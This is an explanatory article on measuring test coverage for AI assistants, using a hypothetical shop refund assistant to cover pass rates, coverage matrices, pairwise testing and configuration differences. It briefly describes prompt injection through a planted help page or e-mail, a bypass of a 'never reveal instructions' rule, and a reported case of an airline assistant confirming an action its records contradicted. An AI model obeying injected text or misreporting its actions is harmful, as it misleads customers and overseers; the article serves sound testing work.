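# Test coverage for AI systems: what was tested, on which path, how many times, and what was left out

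## What a test of an AI system can show

Testing an AI system means giving it inputs under known conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. Developers test a product before they release it, and everyone else usually sees only the number of tests and the share passed. These results are evidence only about the parts of the system that the testers exercised, in the configuration they used, over the number of attempts they made. Any wider claim is an inference, and whether it is sound depends on details that these figures leave out.

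### The model and the system around it

Most current AI products are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, usually with some randomness in the choice of each word. A model cannot look up an order or move money by itself, so a company that wants it to do such things adds a harness, which is ordinary software that builds the model's input, reads its output and carries out its actions. The system under test is the model and everything around it that shapes what users get, including prompts, tools, filters, memory, permissions and the software that serves the model.

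*How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation page on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model emits a structured request with the name of a tool and some arguments. Code outside the model extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back. The model then either emits another request or produces a final answer. *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models, in which the developer's application executes the code.

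Testers also use "harness" for the software that runs and scores their tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software an "evaluation harness" to distinguish it from the model's harness. It adds that evaluating an "agent" (a model that acts through tools) means evaluating the model and its harness together.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small 2D puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings changed, so that the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of older material. The same model's score rose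 from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the benchmark's operator later measured a gap of the same kind with another OpenAI model.

### One refund request, step by step

For example, an online shop might use an assistant to handle refunds. The assistant has four tools, which let it look up orders, issue refunds, send e-mails and search the shop's help articles. Customers reach it through web chat, e-mail or an API (a direct software connection) that partner companies use, and it works in two languages. Under two fixed rules, a human must approve any refund over $100, and the assistant may access only the signed-in customer's own orders.

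A customer writes in the web chat that a $140 jacket arrived torn and she wants a refund. Her request passes through ten steps.

1. Channel: the chat page sends her message to the shop's server. An e-mail or a partner's API call would come in through different code. (Ordinary code.)
2. Sign-in: the server checks her session and attaches her customer number. An e-mail carries no session, so on that channel the harness has to identify her some other way. (Ordinary code.)
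3. Prompt assembly: the harness joins the shop's standing instructions, the descriptions of the four tools, the conversation so far and the new message into one text. (Ordinary code.)
4. Retrieval: the harness searches the help articles and adds the ones that match, such as the returns policy. (Ordinary code, though what it finds depends on what the articles contain that day.)
5. Model: the model reads all this and emits a request to look up the order. With the order details in hand, it emits a second request, for a refund of $140. (Varies from run to run.)
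6. Parsing: the harness extracts the tool's name and the arguments from the model's output. (Ordinary code, which has to cope with whatever the model produces.)
7. Permission check: code compares the owner of the order with the signed-in customer, then compares the amount with $100. It holds this request until a member of staff approves it. (Ordinary code, plus one human decision.)
8. Tool: the payment code issues the refund and returns a result, which goes back to the model. (Ordinary code.)
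9. Output filter: the model has now written a reply, and code searches the text for things that must not leave the shop, such as card numbers. (Ordinary code, working on text that varies.)
10. Reply: the chat page displays the message. (Ordinary code delivers it; the wording varies.)

These components and their settings make up the production path, the full sequence that a real user's request passes through. A surface is any place on this path where the system takes input, acts or produces output, and could therefore fail. The chat box, the refund tool and the collection of help articles are all surfaces.

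Most of the steps are conventional software. The model runs three times in this exchange, once each for the lookup, the refund and the reply, and each time its output can differ from what it produced for the last customer with a torn jacket.

### Fixed steps and varying steps

The permission check should hold a $140 refund for approval on every attempt, so a tester can go through it case by case. The rule covers only refunds over $100, so refunds of $99.99 and exactly $100.00 should go through, while one of $100.01 should wait for approval. A refund on somebody else's order should fail whatever the amount. One attempt at each case is enough for that version of the code and that starting state, and any failure is a bug, even if the check passes 98% of its cases. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by the security consultancy NVISO, makes the general point that input validation, output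 filtering, authentication and rate limits remain deterministic when a company puts a model in the middle, and conventional tests still work on them.

Correctness works differently for the model's part of the system. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls it "distributional rather than point-valued". Many different replies to the torn-jacket message would be acceptable, and the model may produce any of them or an unacceptable one, so a test can pass on one attempt and fail on the next even though nobody has changed anything. A single pass shows that the assistant can handle the message, but testers need repeated attempts to estimate how often it does. A few attempts can still miss frequent failures. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of passing three attempts in a row.

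With most models, the shop could remove most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. NVISO recommends doing this, with a fixed random seed, to make repeat tests more reproducible, but warns that the model can still break policy or be manipulated. Even if the assistant always gives the same answer to the same wording, the shop still has to estimate how well it handles the thousands of wordings that customers will use.

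A test that goes through the chat box exercises both kinds of step at once, and its result can mislead about either. Suppose a tester poses as a customer and asks for the $140 refund twenty times, and no money leaves without approval. The permission check may have held all twenty requests. Or the model may have followed its instructions, told the customer to wait for a colleague, and never requested the refund. In that case the permission check never ran, and the results would have been the same if someone had deleted it.

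The opposite problem is a reply that misreports what the code did. In August 2026, View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* reported one passenger's account of asking Delta's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The assistant's message confirmed that it had done so, but the refund record listed both flights, and Delta had returned all 32,400 miles. The blogger guesses that the assistant submitted a cancellation of the whole ticket, or that Delta's reservation system treated its request as one; nobody can tell which from outside. Either way, a test that checked only the message would have passed. Anthropic calls the final state of the environment the outcome, as distinct from what the agent claims about it. For the refund assistant, the outcome is in the shop's payment records.

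### "We ran 500 tests and 98% passed"

Suppose the shop's developers now report that the assistant passed 98% of 500 tests. That means 10 tests failed, but it is hard to conclude much more from these figures.

The refund assistant works in three channels and two languages, so 500 test conversations in web chat in one language cover only one of six combinations. Worse gaps lie further inside the system. *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow* (Bahmad, 2026) describes a hypothetical support bot whose developers attack the chat input thoroughly and scan every output for leaks. The bot passes these tests. After launch, someone with write access to its document store, which the test plan never mentioned, plants a page with hidden instructions. An ordinary question causes the bot to retrieve the page, and the model follows the instructions. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a real attack of this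 type on its Copilot assistant, in which the hidden instructions arrived in an e-mail. The refund assistant has both openings, since it reads e-mail and retrieves help articles.

Developers also often test with a shorter prompt, a different model version or a dummy payment service, and any of these could change the result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% on the benchmark's standard harness and 98.6% on one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. At a lower effort setting, it scored 99.9% on the second harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, treats the standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and the other as a measure of what the model does with its maker's features, and it now labels each condition. Reports of the scores can easily omit these labels. According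 to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and TNW admits that its own coverage did the same. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, out of frustration with papers that report different numbers for the same model name on the same benchmark. Often a reader cannot tell whether the harness, the sampling settings, the choice of tasks or the version of the scoring program explains the difference.

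The pass rate also depends on what the developers counted as a test. If 400 of the 500 tests were checks of fixed code and all passed, the ten failures fell among the other 100 tests, which were conversations. The assistant would then have mishandled one conversation in ten, even with a reported pass rate of 98%.

Even if all 500 tests were conversations, "test" can mean either a scenario or a run. A scenario is one test situation, with its input, starting state and pass criterion. A run is one execution of a scenario. (Anthropic calls these a "task" and a "trial".) The developers may have written 500 scenarios and run each once, or written ten and run each fifty times. If they wrote ten, all ten failures could belong to one scenario, which would then have failed in 20% of its runs while the other nine never failed. If they wrote 500, they have seen more situations but know little about any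 one of them. A scenario that failed once may fail always or seldom, and some of the 490 that passed may fail one time in five. Two customers with the same torn jacket would have reason to complain if they got different answers, whatever the overall pass rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term outcome consistency for whether an agent succeeds or fails consistently on repeated attempts at the same task, and notes that inconsistent approvals and denials erode users' trust.

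More scenarios help only if they differ in ways that matter. In NVISO's opening story, a chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its instructions, and it passed a suite full of known attacks on that rule. Two days after launch, a user got around the rule with a variation that the suite did not contain. A set of refund scenarios in which every customer deserves the money has a similar weakness, because an assistant that refunded everyone would pass. The pass criterion also needs checking. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the scoring program rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score was 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness.

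Presumably someone then looked at the ten failures and reworded the assistant's instructions. Those instructions go into every prompt, so the 490 passes came from an earlier version of the assistant. Rerunning the ten failed scenarios once each would provide little evidence that the new wording fixed them, because a scenario that fails 20% of the time has an 80% chance of passing its next run even without a fix.

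Finally, a pass rate doesn't show what the developers skipped, because a test that nobody ran counts as neither a pass nor a failure. Test plans for conventional software have long had a heading for features not tested. For agents, Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when testing is enough, so each project decides for itself. They advise organizations to report more than a pass rate. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on implicit assumptions, conflate different notions of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

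A coverage statement is the part of a test report where the testers state what they tested, in which configuration and how many times, and what they did not test. For a refund assistant, it might read: "We ran 50 scenarios ten times each, in web chat and in one language, with the production model and instructions and a dummy payment service. Of the 500 runs, 490 passed. We have changed nothing since. We did not test e-mail, the partner API or the second language."

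## Listing the surfaces and measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a list that the tests have reached, so someone has to draw up the list first. Anything left off it will also be missing from the report. The refund assistant's testers could name e-mail, the partner API and the second language as untested in their coverage statement only because they knew all three existed. In Bahmad's hypothetical support bot, the test plan never mentioned the document store, so a report that followed the plan could not have listed it as a gap.

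### Building the list

The ten steps of the torn-jacket request are a start, but they cover only part of the system. The request never called the e-mail tool or ran the code that handles partners' API calls. Testers should therefore work from the architecture, meaning the components the shop has deployed and the connections between them. They can then check other records for surfaces that a component diagram leaves out.

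A tool can have wider permissions than its description suggests. If the look-up tool connects to the order database with an account that can read every customer's orders, the list needs an entry for other customers' orders, because only the own-orders rule prevents the person in the chat from seeing them. Help articles and the results of tool calls also need their own entries, because they bring text to the model outside the three channels.

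User roles add more entries. Besides signed-in customers, there are people who write from an unknown e-mail address, partners' software acting for the partners' own customers, staff who approve refunds over $100, and staff who edit help articles. Some customers will also write in a third language or switch languages halfway through.

Stored state is easy to overlook because it isn't a component. A customer might ask for a refund in web chat, wait for approval, and then ask again by e-mail. Either request would be fine alone, but together they could lead the shop to refund her twice. Testers can also use past incidents, at the shop or elsewhere, to find cases they wouldn't have thought of. After reading about the Delta passenger who wanted to cancel one of two flights, the shop's testers might add a case where a customer wants to return one of three items in an order.

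Software can do part of this work. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) describes a program that reads a system's source code and lists its agents, the tools each agent may and may not call, and the hand-offs between agents. Each entry is an obligation that at least one test must exercise. One of OpenAI's published examples, a customer-service system for an airline, has three agents and two tools. It yields 13 obligations: 3 agents, 2 permitted pairings of agent and tool, 4 forbidden pairings and 4 hand-offs. The program can list only what the developers declared, so if they haven't said whether an agent may use a tool, that pairing yields no obligation. The shop's two fixed rules would not appear either, because they restrict the amount and the order in a refund request, not whether the assistant may use the refund tool.

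A team's existing tests are a poor substitute for a list of surfaces, because a list compiled from them would have the same gaps. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. The projects' quality checks mostly validate basic functionality and constrain high-risk actions, but they do not consistently limit what the model can influence across all the surfaces where it acts. Huo and colleagues cite another study of open-source agents, in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

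Someone outside the test team should then look for omissions, because people who check their own list tend to miss the same things twice. The Australian Government's AI technical standard partly requires this. Statement 26 requires agencies to keep testers and developers somewhat independent of each other, and Statement 27 requires them to have a human verify that the test design is complete. The shop could ask someone from the payments team to list every way money or customer data could leave the shop, without seeing the testers' list.

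Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many surfaces both have missed. Suppose the testers list 40 surfaces and the outsider lists 20, of which 16 are among the 40. The testers found 80% of the outsider's surfaces, which suggests that their 40 are about 80% of all surfaces, or about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 44, so both missed about six. This estimate assumes that the two sides worked independently and that every surface was equally easy to spot. Both sides tend to miss obscure surfaces, so the true number is probably higher.

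### A percentage needs a denominator

Kahani and Bagherzadeh define coverage as the share of obligations that at least one test has exercised. They score an empty list of obligations as 100%, so a system whose developers declared no restrictions has full restriction coverage.

Even with a longer list, the choice of what to count can greatly change the result. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much code the developers' own tests ran in ten open-source agents. They calculated coverage both for the whole codebase and for only the code that depends on the model's output, such as the code that extracts tool calls. In RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, the tests ran 21% of all lines but only 5% of the model-dependent ones. In Kimi Code, a coding agent, the figures were 72% and 93%.

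The comparison also depends on the unit counted. On average across the ten agents, tests cover 44% of lines in the model-dependent code, against 49% in the codebase as a whole. The order reverses for branches, the alternative routes a program can take at each decision, with 41% covered in the model-dependent code and 37% overall. All four percentages are accurate, but a reader who sees only one needs to know which code it covers and whether it counts lines or branches.

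### The coverage matrix

The channel, the language and the tool are the conditions that most obviously change what the refund assistant does. With three channels, two languages and four tools, a coverage matrix has 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 cells, one for each combination. Suppose the testers' 50 scenarios use all four tools, but only in English web chat.

| Channel and language | Look up order | Issue refund | Send e-mail | Search help articles |
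|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat, English | Tested | Tested (dummy payment service) | Tested | Tested |
| Web chat, second language | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| E-mail, English | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| E-mail, second language | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Partner API, English | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
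| Partner API, second language | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The suite has called all four tools, so its tool coverage is 100%, but it has filled only 4 of the 24 cells in the matrix, or 17%. The shop could truthfully advertise 100% tool coverage even though no tester has ever sent the assistant an e-mail.

Each filled cell should also give the number of scenarios and runs, since otherwise one successful look-up and two hundred varied ones would look the same. Some cells may be impossible. If the shop decided not to offer refunds through the partner API, the testers should remove those two cells from the denominator, leaving 22, and explain why. They should also send at least one refund request through that API to confirm that the system refuses it.

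### Choosing which cells to fill first

If the shop can't fill all 20 empty cells before launch, it has to weigh severity (how bad a failure would be) and exposure (how often or how easily people could trigger one). A wrong refund loses money and a wrong look-up can reveal another customer's address, while a bad search of the help articles usually wastes a few minutes of a customer's time. To estimate exposure, suppose 75% of conversations arrive through web chat, 15% by e-mail and 10% through the partner API, and a fifth of each channel's conversations are in the second language. E-mails in the second language would then make up 3% of all conversations.

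It is safer to use severity to choose which cells must have some tests, and exposure to set how many. Multiplying a severity score by the share of traffic would badly underrate the e-mail cells, because an attacker can choose the channel. If the harness identifies e-mail senders less reliably than web-chat customers, people who want refunds on other customers' orders will use e-mail, even if few honest customers do.

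On that basis, the shop would start with refunds and look-ups by e-mail, where the own-orders rule depends on identification code that web chat never runs. Refunds through the partner API might come next, because a partner's software can repeat a mistake a thousand times before anyone reads a reply. Second-language web chat has as much traffic as all e-mail, but it shares its sign-in and permission code with English web chat, so the shop mainly needs to test how well the model handles the language. Help-article searches through the partner API can probably wait.

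### When covering all pairs is enough

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of scenarios needed. Testers choose scenarios so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once, and accept that many combinations of three or more will go untested. The refund assistant's 24 cells contain 26 pairs: 6 of channel and language, 12 of channel and tool, and 8 of language and tool. Twelve well-chosen cells cover all 26. The suite that tests only the four English web-chat cells covers 9 of them, so it has 35% pair coverage, along with 100% tool coverage and 17% matrix coverage.

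The saving grows with the number of conditions. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, describe a system with 34 valid combinations of operating system, browser, network and database, where 9 tests cover every valid pair. Nine can also be enough for a larger set. Consider only refund requests, and vary the channel, the language, the amount (under, exactly or over $100), the refunds already made on the order (none, part or all of it) and whose order it is. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations, and these nine requests contain every pair:

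| | Channel | Language | Amount | Already refunded | Order belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web chat | Second | Under $100 | None | Someone else |
| 2 | Web chat | English | Exactly $100 | Part | Customer |
| 3 | Web chat | English | Over $100 | All | Someone else |
| 4 | E-mail | English | Under $100 | Part | Someone else |
| 5 | E-mail | Second | Exactly $100 | All | Customer |
| 6 | E-mail | English | Over $100 | None | Customer |
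| 7 | Partner API | English | Under $100 | All | Customer |
| 8 | Partner API | English | Exactly $100 | None | Someone else |
| 9 | Partner API | Second | Over $100 | Part | Customer |

The argument for stopping at pairs comes from records of past faults. Qin and colleagues cite analyses of fault reports from several software projects, which found that testing all pairs could detect over 70% of the faults and testing all triples about 90%. Under what NIST calls the interaction rule, one or two conditions trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. For very strong assurance, NIST points to testing combinations of four to six conditions, which in multiple studies detected every fault that exhaustive testing found. Qin and colleagues also compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of combinations a suite covers is a valid predictor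 of how well it detects faults.

Testing every pair can still miss a lot. The nine refund requests leave out the most ordinary case, in which a customer wants less than $100 back on her own order and has had no refund yet. Any two of those conditions occur together somewhere in the table, but all three never do. The shop should refuse six of the nine requests, either because the order belongs to someone else or because it has already been refunded in full. Those six may never reach the approval check, so their tests could pass even if the check were broken. The shop would do better to test each reason for refusal separately and use pairs for requests that should go through.

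The records of past faults also come from conventional software, where a bad combination normally fails every time, so one test is enough to find it. With a model involved, a single run may miss it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, make a related point about training data. A combination has to appear often enough for a model to learn from it, so recording only whether it appears is not sufficient. This was a pilot study with classical machine-learning algorithms, and it provides no direct evidence about test suites for language models. *TestifAI* (2026), which is about testing deep-learning systems, describes the idea that most failures involve only a few interacting conditions as an assumption of the method.

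Testing every pair of conditions rather than every combination is therefore reasonable where ordinary code handles the conditions and testers repeat any scenario whose result can vary. Testers should also add by hand the larger combinations that could do serious harm. Suppose the second language writes decimals with a comma and the code that cleans up incoming e-mails strips commas out. A customer's request for 40,00 would then become a request for 4000, but only when she asks for a refund, by e-mail, in that language.

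### Requirements and code

A matrix records the conditions under which tests ran, while requirements tracing links each test to the requirement, design decision or known risk it was meant to check. Coverage is then the share of requirements with at least one test. This works well for the shop's two fixed rules, but it can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a test may be linked to a requirement without checking it. For example, if the testers link twenty refund scenarios to the approval rule and every refund is under $100, tracing marks the rule as covered even though no scenario triggers it.

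Under two recent proposals, a rule doesn't count as covered just because the agent never broke it. *Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes a measure for "skills", which are written instructions that an agent follows for particular kinds of task. For each constraint in the instructions, labellers first decide whether the situation it applies to came up in the run. A language model can do the labelling at scale, after its labels are compared with human labels on a sample. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restriction as covered only if there is a record such as a logged attempt or a rejection. Across ten example systems, their generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted pairings of agent and tool and 36 of 48 hand-offs. Tests designed to provoke violations did so for 23 of 248 forbidden pairings.

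Code coverage is the share of lines or branches that the tests run. It suits the harness, and there is some evidence that untested harness code contains real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator to reach the model-dependent code that developers' tests had missed. It detected 43 of 250 past harness bugs, while the best existing generator detected 2. It also found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. The researchers evaluated their own tool, but the developers had no obvious reason to confirm bugs that weren't there.

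A line can run without any test checking its result, so researchers also use the mutation score, the share of deliberately inserted code faults that a test suite detects. For the model-dependent code in the ten agents, the score averaged 34%. Code coverage also doesn't measure how well the prompt and the model are tested. If the shop rewrote all of the assistant's instructions, the report of which lines ran might not change. Researchers have tried to measure coverage inside neural networks by counting the neurons a test suite activates, but according to *RACC* (2026) these measures become impractical at the size of a large language model.

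### AgentAssay's five measures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five coverage measures for agents. This is a technical report in which a single author evaluates his own tool.

- Tool coverage = tools called ÷ tools available. One trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones, as Bhardwaj himself points out.
- Path coverage = distinct paths seen ÷ estimated number of possible paths, where a path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in a run. Usually nobody can count the possible paths, so the tool can borrow an estimate that ecologists use for unseen species: d + f₁² / (2f₂). Here d is the number of paths seen, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice.
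- State coverage = 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states seen, after simplification to a finite set, and λ is the number that testers expect for this type of agent.
- Boundary coverage = parameter boundaries tested ÷ all parameter boundaries, where the boundaries are the lowest and highest values that each tool's parameters can take.
- Model coverage = models tested ÷ models that the agent should support.

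Estimated path coverage can fall when testing improves. Suppose the shop's testers have seen 12 paths, four of them once and two of them twice. The estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16 possible paths, so coverage is 75%. If the next run takes a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 25/4 = 19.25 and coverage drops to 68%. Bhardwaj acknowledges such drops and expects them to fade as testing continues. A harder problem is that the estimate covers only paths that the scenarios could produce, so it leaves out paths that only an e-mail can trigger if no scenario starts with one.

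State coverage depends heavily on λ. Testers who see exactly as many states as they expected score 63%. If they had expected half as many, the same runs would score 86%. Bhardwaj concedes that setting λ itself requires testing.

The refund assistant's most important boundary is the $100 threshold, which lies inside the range of amounts that the refund tool accepts. A suite could therefore reach 100% on the boundary measure with the smallest and largest refunds and never try $100.00 or $100.01. Model coverage would be 100% after one run, because the assistant uses only one model.

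Bhardwaj combines the five figures into a geometric mean (the fifth root of their product), so a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero. None of the five accounts for channel or language unless the testers define a state to include them. The English web-chat suite could therefore score well on all five even if 20 of the 24 cells were empty.

There is also little evidence so far that a higher score means finding more faults. The report puts this forward as a proposition and refers to a later section for the empirical test, but that section gives token counts, costs and response times, with no comparison of coverage and faults. Experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. The measures can point testers to gaps, but a high score isn't yet a reason to stop testing. (The report's statistical verdicts are a separate proposal and don't depend on these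 measures.)

### What the Australian standard and practitioners do

In the Australian standard, criterion 93 of *Statement 26* says that agencies should define how they will measure test coverage. This includes identifying the limitations of existing measures, having a method for measuring code coverage (including for added parts such as prompts, pre-processing and post-processing), and tracing test cases against requirements, design and risks to find gaps. The criterion is a "should", unlike the "must" on testers' independence, so an agency could meet every mandatory criterion in the statement without defining coverage. Criterion 93 sets no minimum percentage. Criterion 94, also a "should", notes that full coverage may not be viable and suggests combinatorial testing.

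A single measure for agents would have been hard to include in the standard, since each project still relies on its own judgement. In their August 2026 article, Huo and colleagues list what practitioners use: edge cases, domain knowledge, samples of recorded runs, clusters of similar user queries and thresholds for acceptable failure. The article is a perspective piece, and the list comes from a separate study of testing practices for agent applications.

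*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, 2026) uses a language model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) to estimate how well a test suite checks the requirements in a prompt. Tests chosen with this measure could uncover over 30% more faults than tests chosen with code coverage. The measure is for code that a model generates from a prompt, so it would not directly help with testing an assistant that talks to customers.

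70% coverage in one project is comparable to 70% in another only if both used the same measure and listed their surfaces in the same way. A team can still use its own measure to compare its releases if it keeps the list fixed or reports what it added.

### Can coverage mean anything when customers can write anything?

When a system accepts free text, the shop can define classes of situation, such as "item arrived damaged", "parcel never came" and "customer wants to return one item of several", and measure coverage over those. The number of possible messages is practically unlimited, so any test suite covers almost none of them individually. The shop can then check how much real traffic falls outside its classes.

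Suppose the shop declares 12 classes and has at least one scenario for each. Two staff members then sort a random sample of 1,000 real conversations into the classes. They place 930, and the other 70 don't fit any class. The testers can now report that they have covered all 12 declared classes, which account for about 93% of conversations. The 70 that didn't fit are worth reading. If 30 of them come from people who received a present and want a refund on an order that somebody else placed, the shop has found a thirteenth class, and a difficult one for a rule that limits each customer to her own orders. Before launch, the shop can sample old help-desk e-mails instead.

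The 93% figure depends on how the classes are defined. A class called "customer has a question" would include nearly every conversation and show nothing, so two conversations should share a class only if the same policy applies to both and the assistant needs the same tools. Each class also needs several wordings. Past traffic contains few attacks and can't include kinds that nobody has tried yet, so hostile situations have to come from the surface list, and their priority should depend on the harm they could do. The shop should repeat the count every few months, because a new partner or a faulty batch of jackets can quickly bring in requests that fit none of the classes.

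## Testing on the path that production uses

In the shop's coverage matrix, the only filled cell for refunds has the note "dummy payment service". This is a path difference, a way in which the test's path differed from the production path. The testers know about this one because they built the dummy service, but they may not know that the help articles in their test copy are three weeks old or that all their requests go to the same server. Either could change what the assistant does.

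### Comparing the two configurations

The simplest way to find such differences is to write down the production configuration layer by layer, do the same for the test, and compare. For the refund assistant, the result might look like this:

| Layer | What customers get | What the tests used | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A dated version that the shop has fixed | The same | None |
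| Reasoning setting | Medium | Medium | None |
| System prompt | The shop's current instructions | The same | None |
| Tools | Four live tools | Three live tools and a dummy payment service | Yes |
| Retrieval data | Help articles that staff edit daily | A copy three weeks old | Yes |
| Filters | Output filter on | Output filter on | None |
| Caching | Conversations that may resume after hours | A new conversation for every run | Yes |
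| Routing | Any of several servers | One server reserved for testing | Yes |
| Hardware | Whatever the model's host uses that day | Not known | Unknown |
| Client build | The public chat page | The staff version of the chat page | Yes |

The reasoning setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Caching keeps the results of earlier processing for reuse, routing determines which server handles a request, and the client build is the version of the chat page in the customer's browser.

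The comparison has added four differences and one unknown to the shop's coverage statement, which mentioned only the dummy payment service. The testers can quickly remove two of these differences by copying the latest help articles and switching to the public chat page. They can measure the effect of routing by running the same few scenarios on the reserved server and through the normal route. The dummy payment service has to stay, so the report should state its limits. They haven't checked the hardware, so they should list it as "unknown" rather than "same".

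Testers should record settings from the running system where they can, because a setting in a configuration file may never reach the model. Epoch AI, which runs benchmarks independently, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), at three levels of reasoning effort. It sent its requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many hosting companies. One of those companies, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the correct effort level from OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Anyone who recorded "high" from their own settings would have been wrong. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of checks that Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight Kimi models, publishes for companies that host them. The first check is whether the host enforces parameters such as temperature, and no benchmark should start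 until the host passes it.

Defaults also change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its coding assistant, from high to medium. Most users kept the new default until Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. During those five weeks, anyone testing Claude Code at high effort was using a different setting from most users.

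Two recent studies argue that a model's name is too imprecise to identify the service people use. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) identifies each service by its provider, model, product tier, numerical precision, decoding settings and region. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes the context limit, reliability and time of measurement. The time belongs in the shop's record too, because a comparison made in June is weak evidence about October if the host has changed its servers in between.

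### Following one marked request

Even if the two configurations match, a test request may not reach the model. Suppose a tester sends 200 messages from one computer, each trying to get a refund on somebody else's order. After 160 messages, the shop's server starts limiting that computer and answers the rest with a canned reply, "We're very busy, please try again later". No refund is issued in those 40 runs, so a script that looks only for wrongful refunds counts them as passes. If four of the first 160 attempts succeeded, the model's failure rate is 2.5%, but the script reports 2%. If the server had cut the tester off after 20 messages, 180 of the 200 runs would have tested only the message limit.

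Epoch AI ran into this problem when it ran the same open models through different hosts. Some returned rate-limit errors, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and marked the answer wrong if every retry failed, which lowered those hosts' scores. In a test for harmful behaviour, the same empty answer would raise the score because it contains nothing harmful.

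To avoid this, the testers can send a request they are able to follow. They create a customer and an order that exist only for the test, and attach a unique code to the request's technical header. The harness copies the code into every log entry it writes for that request. After sending the torn-jacket message, the testers search the logs for the code and check that:

1. the chat server received the message and attached the right customer number;
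2. the prompt contained the current instructions, the four tool descriptions and at least one help article;
3. the model ran three times and requested first a look-up and then a refund of $140;
4. the permission check held the refund, and a member of staff approved it;
5. the payment service (here the dummy) received the right amount, and the output filter examined the reply before the chat page displayed it.

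For each of the other scenarios, the testers should decide beforehand how far the request should get through the system. A request to refund someone else's order, for example, should reach the permission check and stop there. If the logs show that the model refused and never requested the refund, the run counts as good behaviour by the model but not as a test of the permission check. Runs that ended before reaching the model count as neither, and the testers should repeat them or report them as void.

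Marking a request must not change the path it takes. If a programmer has added a line that skips the fraud check for test customers, the marked request follows a path that no real customer uses. The code should also stay out of the text that the model reads, because the model could recognise it as a sign of a test. If the shop stores replies to common questions, ten identical test messages may produce one model call and nine copies of the stored reply, so the testers should count model calls as well as replies.

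The logs should include the exact text sent to the model, because a faulty prompt may not cause an error. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer tested Kimi K2 on vLLM, open-source software for running language models, using a benchmark of about 4,000 requests. The model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot AI's own service. vLLM had silently dropped a setting that adds a marker opening the assistant's turn, so the prompt ended right after the user's message and the model often continued the conversation in plain text. Almost every request still completed without an error. The developer found the fault by building the prompt by hand and sending it through a lower-level interface, which eliminated most of the failures. After this and another prompt fault were fixed, valid tool calls rose to about 1,000. For the subtlest faults, the developer recommends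 inspecting the sequence of token IDs, the numbers into which software converts the text before the model reads it.

### The August 2025 routing error

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These servers were configured for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once (a token is a word or part of one), and they gave worse answers to ordinary short requests. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them.

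About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Because each user sends many requests, misrouting a small share of them can affect a large share of users. The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to get the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while their colleagues noticed none, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

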